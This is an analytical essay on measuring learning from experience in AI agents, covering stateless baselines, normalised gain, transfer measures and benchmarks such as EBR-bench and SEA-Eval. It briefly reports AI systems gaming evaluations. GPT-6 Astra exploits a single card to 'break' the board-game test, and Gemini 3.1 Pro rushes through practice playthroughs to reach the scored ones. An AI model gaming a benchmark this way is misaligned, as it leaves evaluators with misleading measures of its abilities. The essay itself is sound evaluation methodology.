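
The same method can also produce new knowledge, depending on how the program uses the result. *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning* (Flann and Dietterich, 1989) gives an example from LEX2, the successor to LEX. After solving the integral of 5x², the program concludes that whenever a constant multiplies a power of x, the best first step is to take the constant outside. Its analysis of the example showed only that this step works, so the conclusion that it is the best step is a guess. The guess is wrong for the integral of 0x⁴, where the program should simply multiply out the zero. A learned preference can therefore include a claim about the world, even when the program's only observable gain is speed.

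Whether a system can do more after learning can depend on what the evaluator counts as success. Dietterich describes LEAP, a program for designing computer chips, which could produce any legal design before it learned. It then learned from designers' choices to prefer steps like theirs. If any legal design counts as a success, LEAP can do no more than before, but if only good designs count, it has gained an ability, because it previously had no way of telling good designs from merely legal ones.

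### The cost of using what was learned

It might seem that a correct shortcut can do no harm. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, pointed out that a program has to check whether a rule applies every time it might use it. The rule is worth keeping only if its total benefits exceed the total cost of these checks. This became known as the utility problem. Per decision, the balance is:

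net saving = (share of decisions where the rule applies × search saved when it does) − cost of checking

If a learned rule saves 200 steps but applies to only one decision in 100, it saves an average of two steps per decision. If checking whether the rule applies takes three steps each time, the program is slower with the rule than without it. A program that keeps everything it learns can accumulate many such rules.

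Minton's system, PRODIGY, discarded rules that it estimated would take more time to use than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf's review of Minton's book on the system (*Book Review*, 1991), PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. The tests covered stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast with its learned rules as without them, close to its speed with handwritten rules. Most of the useful rules came from analysing failed choices and conflicts between goals, rather than successes.

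The gain was consistent but smaller than Zito-Wolf expected from the theory of search. Rules that cut the number of options at each step should reduce the search by a larger factor as problems grow, as in the example with 59,049 and 58 paths. He found no clear evidence of this in Minton's data, and was unsure whether the testing, the presentation or PRODIGY itself was the cause. A constant threefold gain lets a search with three options per step go only one step deeper, so on this evidence practice did little to widen the range of problems PRODIGY could solve.

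Later work found that the benefits also depend on the type of problem. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) reports that explanation-based learning does not speed up some kinds of problem, and traces PRODIGY's success to non-recursive explanations, which do not repeatedly apply the same reasoning to itself. *COMPOSER* presents a statistical method for deciding which rules to keep, and its experiments cast doubt on how well non-recursive rules work. Researchers therefore still disagreed about how to predict which rules would speed up problem solving.

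Because of the utility problem, the budget in a success-against-budget curve must include the resources a system uses to consult what it has learned. If an evaluator counts only the paths searched, a rule that shortens the search looks beneficial even when checking it makes the program slower overall. Notes in an AI agent's saved state add similar overhead, since the model has to read them and they take up room in its context. This overhead may partly explain why some systems in *EvoHarnessBench* got worse when developers added tools and stored skills, although the additions may also have misled them. Practice uses resources too. If it takes 100,000 tokens and saves 500 tokens on each later task, it reduces total token use only after 200 tasks.

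Even a clearly useful speed-up may depend little on experience. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* predicts that the program STATIC, which analyses the rules of a task without solving any practice problems, can match PRODIGY's learning in some cases. In those cases PRODIGY does get faster after practice, but it could have gained the same speed from analysing the rules alone.

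## How an experiment separates learning from ability already present

To measure how much experience raised a system's score, an evaluator needs to know what the same system would have scored without it. Suppose an agent works through three tasks and scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The scores may have risen because the system learned or because the later tasks were easier. The evaluator can check by running the same system on the same tasks again, clearing its context and saved state before each one. If this stateless run also produces 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, experience contributed nothing. If it produces 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, experience added 0.1 on the second task and 0.3 on the third.

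Asawa and colleagues call this difference the gain:

gain on a task = stateful score − stateless score

Whatever makes a task easy or hard for the system affects both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The difference can also show learning when an agent's scores stay flat. An agent that scores 0.5 on every task has learned a good deal if its stateless scores fall from 0.5 to 0.1 as the tasks get harder. A strong model that scores 0.9 with or without its history has a gain of zero.

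Even when both runs use the same model, harness and budget per task, the gain may reflect more than lessons about the task, because it measures the effect of everything the agent carried forward. A model can see from old transcripts what an acceptable answer looks like, which could help with any database. The transcripts also fill the context and may distract the model, which lowers the gain. To separate these effects from lessons about the task, an evaluator could add a third run in which the agent carries forward an equally long history from an unrelated database. This run would serve the same purpose as the control in a conditioning experiment where a dog gets as many lights and as much food, but never together.

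### Dividing by headroom

A system that scores 0.40 without experience can improve by up to 0.60, while one that scores 0.90 can improve by only 0.10. To compare gains across tasks and systems, Asawa and colleagues divide by this headroom:

normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1, experience produced 0.15 of a possible 0.60 improvement, a normalised gain of 25%.

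The measure, normalised gain, comes from research on physics teaching. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class that rises from 44% to 63%, gaining 19 of a possible 56 points, which is a normalised gain of 0.34 (19/56). His earlier paper, *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (1998), collected results from 62 introductory mechanics courses, whose 6,542 students took a test of basic concepts before and after the course. The 14 traditional courses had an average normalised gain of 0.23, and the 48 courses that relied on discussion and immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Classes that started with higher scores tended to have smaller raw gains (a correlation of −0.49), but normalised gain was almost unrelated to the starting score (+0.02), so Hake thought it suitable for comparing very different classes.

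Hake requested the data in talks and on mailing lists, and acknowledged that this favoured outstanding courses. His baseline was also weaker than a stateless run because it was an earlier score of the same students. The gain therefore includes the effects of everything that happened to them during the term, so he needed the traditional courses for comparison. An evaluator can return an AI system to its state before the tasks, which is impossible with students.

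Later data cast doubt on Hake's near-zero correlation. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) examined 89 science and mathematics courses and found that normalised gain correlated at 0.43 with the starting score. The correlation was only −0.11 for Cohen's d, which divides the raw gain by the standard deviation of the scores instead of the headroom. They also compared men and women in 43 courses, in nearly all of which the men started higher. Men had the larger normalised gain in 33 courses but the larger Cohen's d in only 22. Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups that start with high scores.

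*Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) attributes to Coletta and colleagues the reply that students who reason well may both start higher and learn more, in which case the correlation reflects a real difference in learning. The same could be true of stronger language models. But a raw gain of 0.15 is 25% of the possible improvement from a baseline of 0.40 and 50% from a baseline of 0.70, and it is far from obvious that the second system learned twice as much.

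Dividing by headroom magnifies chance differences most when the baseline is near the maximum. A chance difference of 0.02 becomes a normalised gain of 40% with a baseline of 0.95, but only about 3% with a baseline of 0.40. Normalised gain also has no lower limit. A system that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 has a normalised gain of −400%, which would cancel perfect gains on four other tasks when the results are averaged. Nissen and colleagues describe an alternative called normalised change, which uses separate rules for gains and losses and always lies between −1 and +1.

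The stated maximum may also be impossible to reach. One of Asawa and colleagues' tasks is to forecast furniture sales, and scoring the maximum of 1 requires an error-free forecast for all 75 combinations of product, place and year. If sales depend partly on chance, no forecaster could achieve this, so the real room for improvement is smaller and the normalised gain understates what the system learned. For all these reasons, a normalised gain is much more informative when the evaluator also publishes the two means used to calculate it.

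### Tasks on which learning can show

Asawa and colleagues accept a task only if systems start well below the maximum score, if its problems share a structure that models could not know from training, and if earlier problems provide information that helps with later ones. Their radio-monitoring task meets all three conditions. An agent receives 90 scans of a radio band, one at a time, and after each reports which parts of the band are in use. The transmitters can stay silent for long periods, so an agent that sees only the current scan misses many of them and scores poorly. The transmitters keep their frequencies throughout, so an agent that saw one at 395 MHz in two earlier scans should still report that channel when the transmitter is silent.

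If the scans contained no trace of the silent transmitters, no agent could learn about them. For the same reason, an evaluator can't build such a test by stringing together questions from ordinary benchmarks, because those questions are meant to be diverse and independent.

For each task, Asawa and colleagues asked two or three experts in the field whether knowledge from earlier problems should help with later ones. This is a sensible check, but it does not prove that the task is learnable. If every system shows zero gain, the systems may be poor learners, or the task may not provide enough evidence to learn from. Giving the system a correct set of notes can help narrow this down. If it scores no better with them, either the notes don't help with the task or the system can't use them, and a low gain is weak evidence of how well it learns from experience. If it does score better, its score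 with the notes is a more realistic maximum than 1.

In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) estimated a reference level of this kind for networks that controlled simulated robot arms and learned tasks such as hammering and closing a window by updating their weights. For every pair of ten tasks, they trained a network on one task and then the other, and measured how much the first helped with the second. For each task in their main sequence, they then took the benefit from the most helpful earlier task. These benefits averaged 0.46, on a scale where the maximum is 1. A learner that falls far below this level has missed available help, although one that combined lessons from several tasks could exceed it.

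### Remembered answers and practice effects

A positive gain rules out easier tasks as an explanation, but an agent can also achieve one by storing answers. Shuffling the questions between runs helps a little, because the average gain then does not depend on a single order in which an early question happens to reveal the next answer. Wołczyk and colleagues tried another order of their robot tasks, and their findings did not change.

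A stronger check uses held-out tasks, which the system has never seen. For example, the evaluator stops the agent from updating its notes after question 20, then tests it on new questions, restoring the same notes before each one. The agent can't learn more during the test, so any advantage over the stateless run comes from the first 20 questions.

An evaluator can also change the surface details of a question while keeping its structure. If the shop's data now contain a different number of verified purchases, an agent that stored the old number will answer incorrectly, while an agent that learned which column marks a verified purchase will answer correctly.

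Psychologists have studied the same problem in people, whose scores usually rise when they retake a test of mental ability. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 122 studies with 153,185 participants in total. They found clear gains from retesting, but no further gains after the third test. Scores also rise when the result matters to the people taking the test. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who retook identical tests. Their scores rose on the second attempt and again on the third.

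Part of the gain from retaking a test depends on seeing the same questions again. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reports that meta-analyses found an average gain of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations with an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 with an alternate version. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these gains are about six points and three points.

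The size of the gain also depends on how the alternate test differs from the original. If only the surface details of the questions change, people often gain almost as much as on an identical test, so they must have learned something more general than the answers. A prominent explanation, which Sommer and Arendasy set out in detail, is that people discover which strategies work best on a particular type of question. But the gains don't seem to extend to broader abilities such as general intelligence. So if an AI agent's gain persists when the surface details change, it isn't due to stored answers, but the agent may still have learned only a narrow skill. To see how far the skill extends, the evaluator has to change the structure too, for example by moving the agent to a database with different conventions.

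*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* groups the possible causes of retest gains into a real increase in ability, less influence from factors the test was not meant to measure, and skills specific to the test. The second cause would apply to an anxious person who is calmer on the retest, and to an agent that fails its first question because it misunderstands the required answer format. Sommer and Arendasy also report that people of higher general ability gain more from retesting. This lends some support to Coletta and colleagues' explanation of why classes that start higher may gain more.

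Testers can't erase a person's memory of the first test, so they write parallel forms, which are different sets of questions of equal difficulty. *Auto-Global Examination of Mental State (Auto-GEMS)* describes an online screening test with two such forms. When 73 people took the same form twice within four weeks, their average score rose from 78.48 to 80.67. A comparison in which 39 people took one form and then the other found no evidence of a practice effect, but with so few people it could easily have missed a small one. An AI evaluator who can reset the system instead needs parallel forms to find out what the system can do with its experience beyond repeating its answers.

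### Forward and backward transfer

Experience with one task can also affect performance on others. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed measures of this for neural networks that train on one task after another. After each task, the evaluator tests the network on all the tasks, including those it has not reached yet. The results form a table, here with invented scores:

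| Tested | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after training on task i, let b(j) be the score on task j before any training, and let T be the number of tasks. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on a task the network has not yet trained on:

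forward transfer = average of R(i−1, i) − b(i), for tasks 2 to T

In the table, just before training on each task, the network scores 0.20 on task 2 and 0.30 on task 3. Both scores were 0.10 at the start, so forward transfer is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

Backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on earlier ones:

backward transfer = average of R(T, i) − R(i, i), for tasks 1 to T−1

The score on task 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.60 by the end, and the score on task 2 falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Backward transfer is therefore (−0.20 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.125, which means the network has forgotten some of what it learned. More practice can increase forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network on 20 sets of handwritten digits, with each set rotated by a different angle. Backward transfer was −0.08 when the network saw each example once and −0.40 when it saw each one five times.

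Their networks started from random weights, so b was the score from guessing. A language model may score 0.70 on a task before it has any experience of the task, and the evaluator has to subtract that score instead. Some researchers do not subtract a starting score. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on classifying malicious software, defines forward transfer as the average of all scores on tasks the network has not yet trained on, which gives (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.20 for the table above. Under this definition, a network that had learned nothing would still have a forward transfer of 0.10, and a language model that started at 0.70 on every task and never improved would have 0.70.

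*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses the name "forward transfer" for another comparison. It takes the main network's score on a task just after training on that task and subtracts the score of a separate network trained only on that task. If separate networks scored 0.85 on task 2 and 0.80 on task 3, forward transfer in the example would be (0.05 + 0) / 2 = 0.025. This measure counts earlier tasks as helpful only if they still improve the main network's score after it has trained on the new task.

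Wołczyk and colleagues compare whole learning curves for their robot arms. They average the success rate throughout training on a task, do the same for a network that trains on that task alone, and divide the difference by the second network's headroom. If the averages are 0.55 and 0.40, transfer is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, the same arithmetic as normalised gain. An arm that reaches the same final success rate sooner has positive transfer on this measure. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator might want to measure improvement in performance rather than faster learning. They avoid tasks on which the baseline is perfect, because the formula would then divide by zero.

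Published values of "forward transfer" may therefore measure different things, and readers can compare them only after checking the formula. Backward transfer can also be mismeasured when the system keeps notes. An agent that answers question 3 again after question 20 may just look up its earlier answer, so the evaluator should use a new question of the same type.

### Splitting the gain into stability and plasticity

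A learner needs both stability, the ability to keep what it knows, and plasticity, the ability to take in new information. The 2023 review *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* follows the older practice of measuring stability by backward transfer, so a system is stable if it can still do its old tasks.

Asawa and colleagues measure something else. Their tasks consist of stages, such as the database before and after somebody renames its tables. On the first problem of a new stage, the agent has only its experience of earlier stages, and on the remaining problems it also has experience of the current one. They call the part of the normalised gain that comes from first problems stability, and the rest plasticity:

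stability = (share of problems that come first in a stage × average gain on them) / headroom

plasticity = (share of all other problems × average gain on them) / headroom

Suppose a task has 40 problems in four stages of ten, with a headroom of 0.60. The average gain is 0.06 on the first problem of each stage and 0.16 on the other 36 problems. Stability is then 0.1 × 0.06 / 0.60 = 1%, and plasticity is 0.9 × 0.16 / 0.60 = 24%. They add up to the normalised gain of 25%.

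Stability is small here mainly because only one problem in ten comes first in a stage, so the figure doesn't show that the agent retains almost nothing from one stage to the next. If the agent had gained 0.16 on those problems too, stability would still have been below 3%. The average gains of 0.06 and 0.16 give a fairer comparison, but they also understate retention, because the definition of stability includes the first problem of the task, when the agent has no experience to retain. Plasticity, as Asawa and colleagues use the term, may also include old knowledge, since a lesson from the first stage can help with the fifth problem of the third. Neither figure shows whether the agent could go back and solve problems from the first stage, which is what stability meant in the older usage.

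### Chance

When an agent answers 40 questions in one run, the independent unit of evidence is the whole sequence. If the agent wrongly notes after question 2 that all prices are in dollars, this one mistake may spoil many later answers. If results within a run have a correlation of 0.2, a standard formula for grouped data gives the 40 questions only as much weight as 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 4.5, independent ones.

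More questions per run therefore help much less than more runs. For normally distributed results, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean with five runs, and about 0.47 with 20. Wołczyk and colleagues typically trained 20 times from different random starting points. Asawa and colleagues rightly calculate uncertainty from the variation between whole runs, but they usually ran the stateful system five times and the stateless baseline only once. They argue that the baseline needs no repetition because the order of the questions cannot affect its result, which is true, but the model's random choice of words still can.

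The published uncertainty of the gain leaves out the uncertainty of the baseline. In the radio task, for example, GPT-5.4's total score and gain both have a standard error of 1.001, as if the baseline were known exactly. If one stateless run varied as much as one stateful run, the true standard error of the gain would be about 2.4 times the published one. The real factor is probably smaller, because an early mistake in a stateless run can't spread to later questions.

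Using the same questions in both runs makes the comparison more precise, because questions that are hard in one run tend to be hard in the other. Nissen and colleagues explain that pairing the scores reduces the standard error of the difference without changing its size. If the paired scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls by more than half.

Gains are less reliable for ranking systems, so an experiment may show clearly that systems learn on average without showing which of them learns best. Nissen and colleagues cite the psychometricians Cronbach and Furby, who warned that researchers should usually frame questions about gain scores in another way. One reason is that subtracting one score from the other removes much of the real difference between systems but keeps the noise in both scores. Suppose that 90% of the variation between systems in each score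 is real, and that stateful and stateless scores have a correlation of 0.8 across systems. If the two scores vary equally and their errors are independent, only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or half, of the variation in gains is real.

Retesting only the tasks an agent failed can show a gain even if the agent learned nothing. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks and fails 50 of them. If the evaluator retests only those 50, the agent will solve about 25, and its success rate on them will appear to have risen from 0% to 50%. This is regression to the mean. A count of newly solved tasks, such as the 22 out of 84 in *Learning on the Job*, is convincing only to the extent that fresh attempts without the saved state still fail. Regression to the mean can also distort a ranking of systems by gain, because a system with an unlucky stateless baseline run will have a large gain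 that will probably shrink if the evaluator repeats the baseline.

A rule like Epoch AI's, which counts the better of two results, raises scores by an amount an evaluator can calculate. For two independent results from the same normal distribution, the better one is on average 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the mean. If results have a standard deviation of two objectives, the rule adds a little over one objective. Applying the same rule to the stateless run removes this increase from the comparison if both kinds of run vary equally, but only part of it if experience makes results more variable. With standard deviations of 0.10 in the stateful run and 0.05 in the stateless one, the rule adds about 0.056 to the first score and 0.028 to the second, so a system with no average gain would appear to have gained 0.028.

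## Experiments that repeat the same task

Epoch AI's board game test, EBR-bench, is the most detailed experiment that repeats an identical task. Its results were flat in July 2026 and showed gains in October, but Epoch AI changed the scoring, the instructions, the harness and the game itself in between, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare.

### The game and the first results

In Earthborne Rangers, a player builds a deck of cards and explores a wilderness. Epoch AI uses only the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. In those five days, a player can achieve up to 21 objectives, which are completed missions, unlocked rewards and certain notable events. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play this segment and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

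Epoch AI wanted a game that AI systems would play badly at first, with no obvious obstacle to improving. Earthborne Rangers is obscure enough that models have probably not memorised it in training. It also consists almost entirely of cards with text, so poor vision is unlikely to explain a low score.

The agent receives the rulebook, a card database and a map. In the first version of the test, it played either 10 or 30 times and only the last 20% of the playthroughs counted, so an agent with 30 playthroughs could use the first 24 to explore. The instructions explained this and encouraged the agent to take notes. The agent needed notes because a single playthrough overflows the context several times. Each time, a step called compaction condenses the older text into a summary, and a specific fact may survive only if the agent has written it down.

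Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about as well at the end of 30 playthroughs as at the beginning, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Epoch AI guessed that new human players would achieve between 0 and 8 objectives on their first try, mostly toward the lower end, and expected the AI systems to do better than many of them. The newer models beat older ones only because their first scores were higher.

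The evidence was limited at this stage. Each model had only one to three runs, and Epoch AI warned that the older GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5. The expert score came from one experienced player's account of a recent playthrough. A gain of one objective could easily have gone unnoticed, but a system approaching expert play would have stood out.

### What kept the scores flat

The most common tactical mistakes involved a mechanic called fatigue. In many games, an enemy's attack reduces the player's health points. Here it removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI measured how much fatigue different players took:

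| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

The deck has 24 cards, and the 1 is presumably the card a player draws each round. By this formula, the same small reduction in fatigue adds more rounds for a strong player than for a weak one. Cutting fatigue from 3.5 to 2.1 adds about 2.4 rounds per day, while cutting it from 2.1 to 0.6 adds about 7.3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had therefore closed almost half the gap in fatigue between random and expert play, but had gained only a quarter of the extra rounds.

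Epoch AI also found no improvement in basic tactics such as avoiding fatigue, which a system could in principle learn long before its score rose much. The one apparent exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose fatigue dropped in playthroughs 21 to 24. It was ending each day as quickly as it could to move on to the scored playthroughs, and the methods it used cause no fatigue.

The agents also explored few decks. A player chooses one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. The best deck might allow twice the maximum score of the worst, so an agent with 24 practice playthroughs has good reason to try many. Each model used its most common type in 50% to 100% of its exploratory playthroughs. Newer models did not explore more widely, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

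An agent that has never played another deck can't learn from its notes that the other deck is stronger, however good the notes are. The flat result was therefore partly a failure to gather useful experience, rather than a failure to remember it.

To see how much agents would gain from better notes, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. Agents with the guide achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives than agents that had ten playthroughs and their own notes. Epoch AI considered this modest because the guide was essentially an answer key. The result shows that the agents could use good advice and that their own notes lacked it. But even with the guide they scored well below the expert, so poor notes can't have been the only problem.

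Epoch AI later replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists steps to follow. A note on the July report says the new guide raised scores more than the first did, but gives no figure. The two guides test somewhat different abilities, because a player has to work out how to apply the first guide's general advice but only has to carry out the steps in the second. A large gain from the new guide would show that the systems can follow a good plan, which is easier than finding one.

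Epoch AI also tried letting agents run code and using two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. These informal experiments produced no significant improvement. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems are still fairly limited by what their training covered, but said there might be a simple way to get better results.

### The learning score and the human players

On 27 July, Epoch AI moved to at least ten independent runs per model and began counting the better of the last two playthroughs. It also introduced what it calls an ablated learning score, "ablated" meaning that the experimenter has removed something, in this case most of the practice:

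learning score = better of the last two playthroughs in a long run − better of the two playthroughs in a run of only two

The long run had 10 or 18 playthroughs. In the short run, the agent was told to score as high as possible immediately. Both scores in the subtraction were the better of two results, so the upward bias from choosing the better result largely cancels.

In the short run, the agent can use what it learned in the first playthrough during the second, so the run is not stateless and the learning score measures only what further practice adds. Suppose a system achieves 4 objectives in its first playthrough and 18 in every later one. It scores 18 in both the short run and the long run, so its learning score is zero, although it learned a great deal from one playthrough. A single playthrough would be a better baseline for such a fast learner.

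Between 15 July and 15 August, Epoch AI also had people play the game. It recruited 15 participants from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators and excluded two who dropped out early. The participants' experience with the game varied. The remaining 13 had the same information as the agents and used a text interface to the same game engine. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives and a further 25% for reaching 15.

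Each participant had ten playthroughs, and only the last two counted. Participants could stop early if they declared in advance that the next two would be scored, so nobody could pick their best results afterward. The scores of thirteen acquaintances of the researchers are a useful reference point, but they don't show how people in general would do. Two participants left and were excluded, which also raised the human average if they were struggling.

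Epoch AI calculated human learning differently because it couldn't reset a person for the short run. It subtracted each person's best score in their first two playthroughs from their best score in the two that counted. The participants knew that the first two would not count, so they may have been exploring rather than trying to score, which would inflate their apparent learning. But Epoch AI reviewed the transcripts and found that people had made an earnest effort from the start.

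That is reassuring, but the human and AI learning scores still have different baselines. The comparison would be fairer if the AI systems were also scored the way the humans were, from the first two and last two playthroughs of the same long run.

### An audit of the test

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an independent organisation that audits benchmarks, to examine the first version of EBR-bench. According to Epoch AI's summary of the review, dated 31 July, the auditors thought highly of it as a game test. They also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed on 27 August. Their main criticism was that the test under-elicits learning, meaning that its conditions prevent systems from showing all they can learn.

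The auditors said a system could carry lessons forward through its notes and the summaries made during compaction, and suggested switching both off to measure their effect. Epoch AI replied that the learning score approximates this, because a run of two playthroughs involves far fewer notes and summaries than a run of ten. It considered switching both off impractical when every playthrough needs several compactions. But the learning score can't show whether a gain came from the notes or the summaries.

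The auditors also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often wrote down irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors proposed making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and timing compactions to fall at natural breaks in the game. Epoch AI declined because it considered managing notes and coping with compaction to be abilities worth measuring. It also declined to use the same compaction method for every model, because people who use these models for long tasks would probably use each developer's own method.

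Another suggestion was to allow many more playthroughs. The institute had tried 18 but stopped in September because the extra playthroughs cost much more and made little difference. They could still help better learners. A system that learns nothing in ten playthroughs will probably learn nothing in 18, but one that is still improving at the tenth might keep improving.

Epoch AI's replies are reasonable if the aim is to measure systems as people will use them, because an agent that takes poor notes will also learn poorly at work. They are a weaker defence of the July report's title, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, which is easy to read as a claim about what AI can do under any conditions. Epoch AI accepts that the test probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what systems can learn.

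### One powerful card

GPT-6 Astra then scored far higher than any earlier model. It achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's staff page for Benjamin Ou, one of the test's creators. In Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) called this "a creative way to break" the test. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had used it to its full potential.

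Whether Astra learned to do this depends on how it found the strategy. It had the rulebook and the card database from the beginning, so it may have worked out the card's strength from these. In Dietterich's terms, that would be better use of knowledge it already had. But Astra had to discover through play which events count as objectives, because the instructions don't specify them. If it noticed during practice that the card helped it reach several objectives, experience caused at least part of the improvement.

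Comparing a long run with a run of two, allowing the card in both, would help to settle this. If Astra also got perfect scores in the run of two, it can't have needed much practice. This would not be very surprising, since ARC Prize found that Astra could solve levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline.

The card let Astra skip much of the fatigue management and route planning, but unlike BERT's word matching, it actually solved the task. If practice led Astra to use the card, Astra had learned something about the game. That knowledge may be of little use elsewhere, even in the same game with a different set of cards.

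Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September and removed it from the reference materials. The ban makes the test a better measure of the planning it was designed for, but Epoch AI imposed it after seeing the results. If designers remove every strategy that works too well, the test will never show a system mastering the game. Epoch AI tested several other strong models without the card to check whether older scores were still comparable, and found no significant change.

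The human scores are harder to compare because the human experiment ended before the card was banned. The top human on Epoch AI's chart therefore used a card that the newest AI systems can't use. Even so, Epoch AI reports that frontier models now score above the median human on average, and occasionally as high as the best one.

### The gains of October

In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Epoch AI was reporting scores of five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5, in one experimental setting, and two to three for other frontier models. It also observed that more capable models took better notes.

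The gain of five objectives is almost a quarter of the maximum score, but it is hard to say how precise that estimate is. In September, Epoch AI cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five and stopped publishing charts of its learning results. If scores have a standard deviation of two objectives, the difference between two averages of five runs has a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 objectives. A gain of five would then be clear, but a gain of two to three in any one model could be due to chance. Such gains in several models are stronger evidence than a gain in one.

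Epoch AI also doesn't say which setting produced the gain of five. If it tried several and reported the largest result, chance will have made the gain look somewhat bigger than it is. Settings matter a great deal in this test. Earlier compaction, for example, had raised GPT-5.5's score by about 2.8 objectives, as much as most of the October gains. Using the same setting in the long and short runs only partly removes the setting's effect, because an agent goes through many more compactions in ten playthroughs than in two.

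A harness that Epoch AI has also run since September may help with the narrow choice of decks. It lets a lead agent pass games to up to four helpers, which play at the same time. Epoch AI wanted to know whether this would help systems that keep repeating the same strategy. If such a system improves, the cause may be the division of work as well as practice, so the experiment needs a short run with the same helpers for comparison.

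On balance, the change since July seems real. The institute still gave agents basic tools and left them to organise their own notes, and stronger models began to improve. This also answers part of the audit's criticism by showing that the harness doesn't prevent all learning, although it may still hide some.

### Repeated computer tasks and token use

An agent that already completes a task can still improve by completing it with fewer tokens. Jiang, Ma and colleagues tested this in *SEA-Eval* (April 2026) with everyday computer tasks such as using websites, managing files and running scripts. They recorded whether each agent succeeded and how many tokens it used.

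In the main sequence, an agent starts with an empty memory, performs the same task three times, and then performs two variants of it. A variant keeps the procedure but changes a detail, such as the file name or the website, so a stored answer no longer helps. The first attempt is the stateless baseline for the two repetitions. The variants have no baseline of their own, although experts checked that they were equally hard.

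The researchers ran five agents on 12 easy tasks. Four used Claude Opus 4.6, and the fifth, Codex, used GPT-5.5. The table shows average token use, in thousands, and the reduction in that average from the first attempt to the third.

| Agent | First attempt | Second | Third | First variant | Second variant | Reduction by third attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 198.7 | 78.8 | 63.6 | 96.0 | 139.8 | 68.0% | 95.0% |
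| Claude Code | 252.0 | 94.2 | 99.7 | 171.5 | 104.8 | 60.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905.1 | 1,058.5 | 1,118.7 | 868.7 | 897.5 | 41.3% | 96.7% |
| Hermes | 355.9 | 271.4 | 226.7 | 234.1 | 298.6 | 36.3% | 65.0% |
| Codex | 128.7 | 116.2 | 115.3 | 107.2 | 157.8 | 10.4% | 85.0% |

GenericAgent had the largest reduction, 68.0%, mostly between the first and second attempts. The results don't show whether it also succeeded more often with practice, because Jiang and colleagues give only one success rate per agent. Their framework includes a measure of how success changes over a sequence, but they report no values for it.

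The published rates limit how much success could have risen. Twelve tasks attempted five times each make 60 attempts, and all five percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 60. GenericAgent's 95.0% would be 57 successes and three failures. Its success rate rose from 75% to 100% if all three failures were on first attempts, and fell if they all came later. With so few failures, GenericAgent had little room to show new competence, so the main finding is that it came to need fewer resources for tasks it could mostly do already.

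Jiang and colleagues treat steadily falling token use as the sign of "genuine evolution" and call an agent "pseudo-evolving" if its token use doesn't fall. This criterion is too strict, because an agent that starts out efficient can't reduce its token use much. Codex used fewer tokens on its first attempt than any other agent, and practice reduced its use by only about 10%. The researchers recognise that its efficient start explains the small reduction, but an evaluator who looked only at the reduction would rank Codex last.

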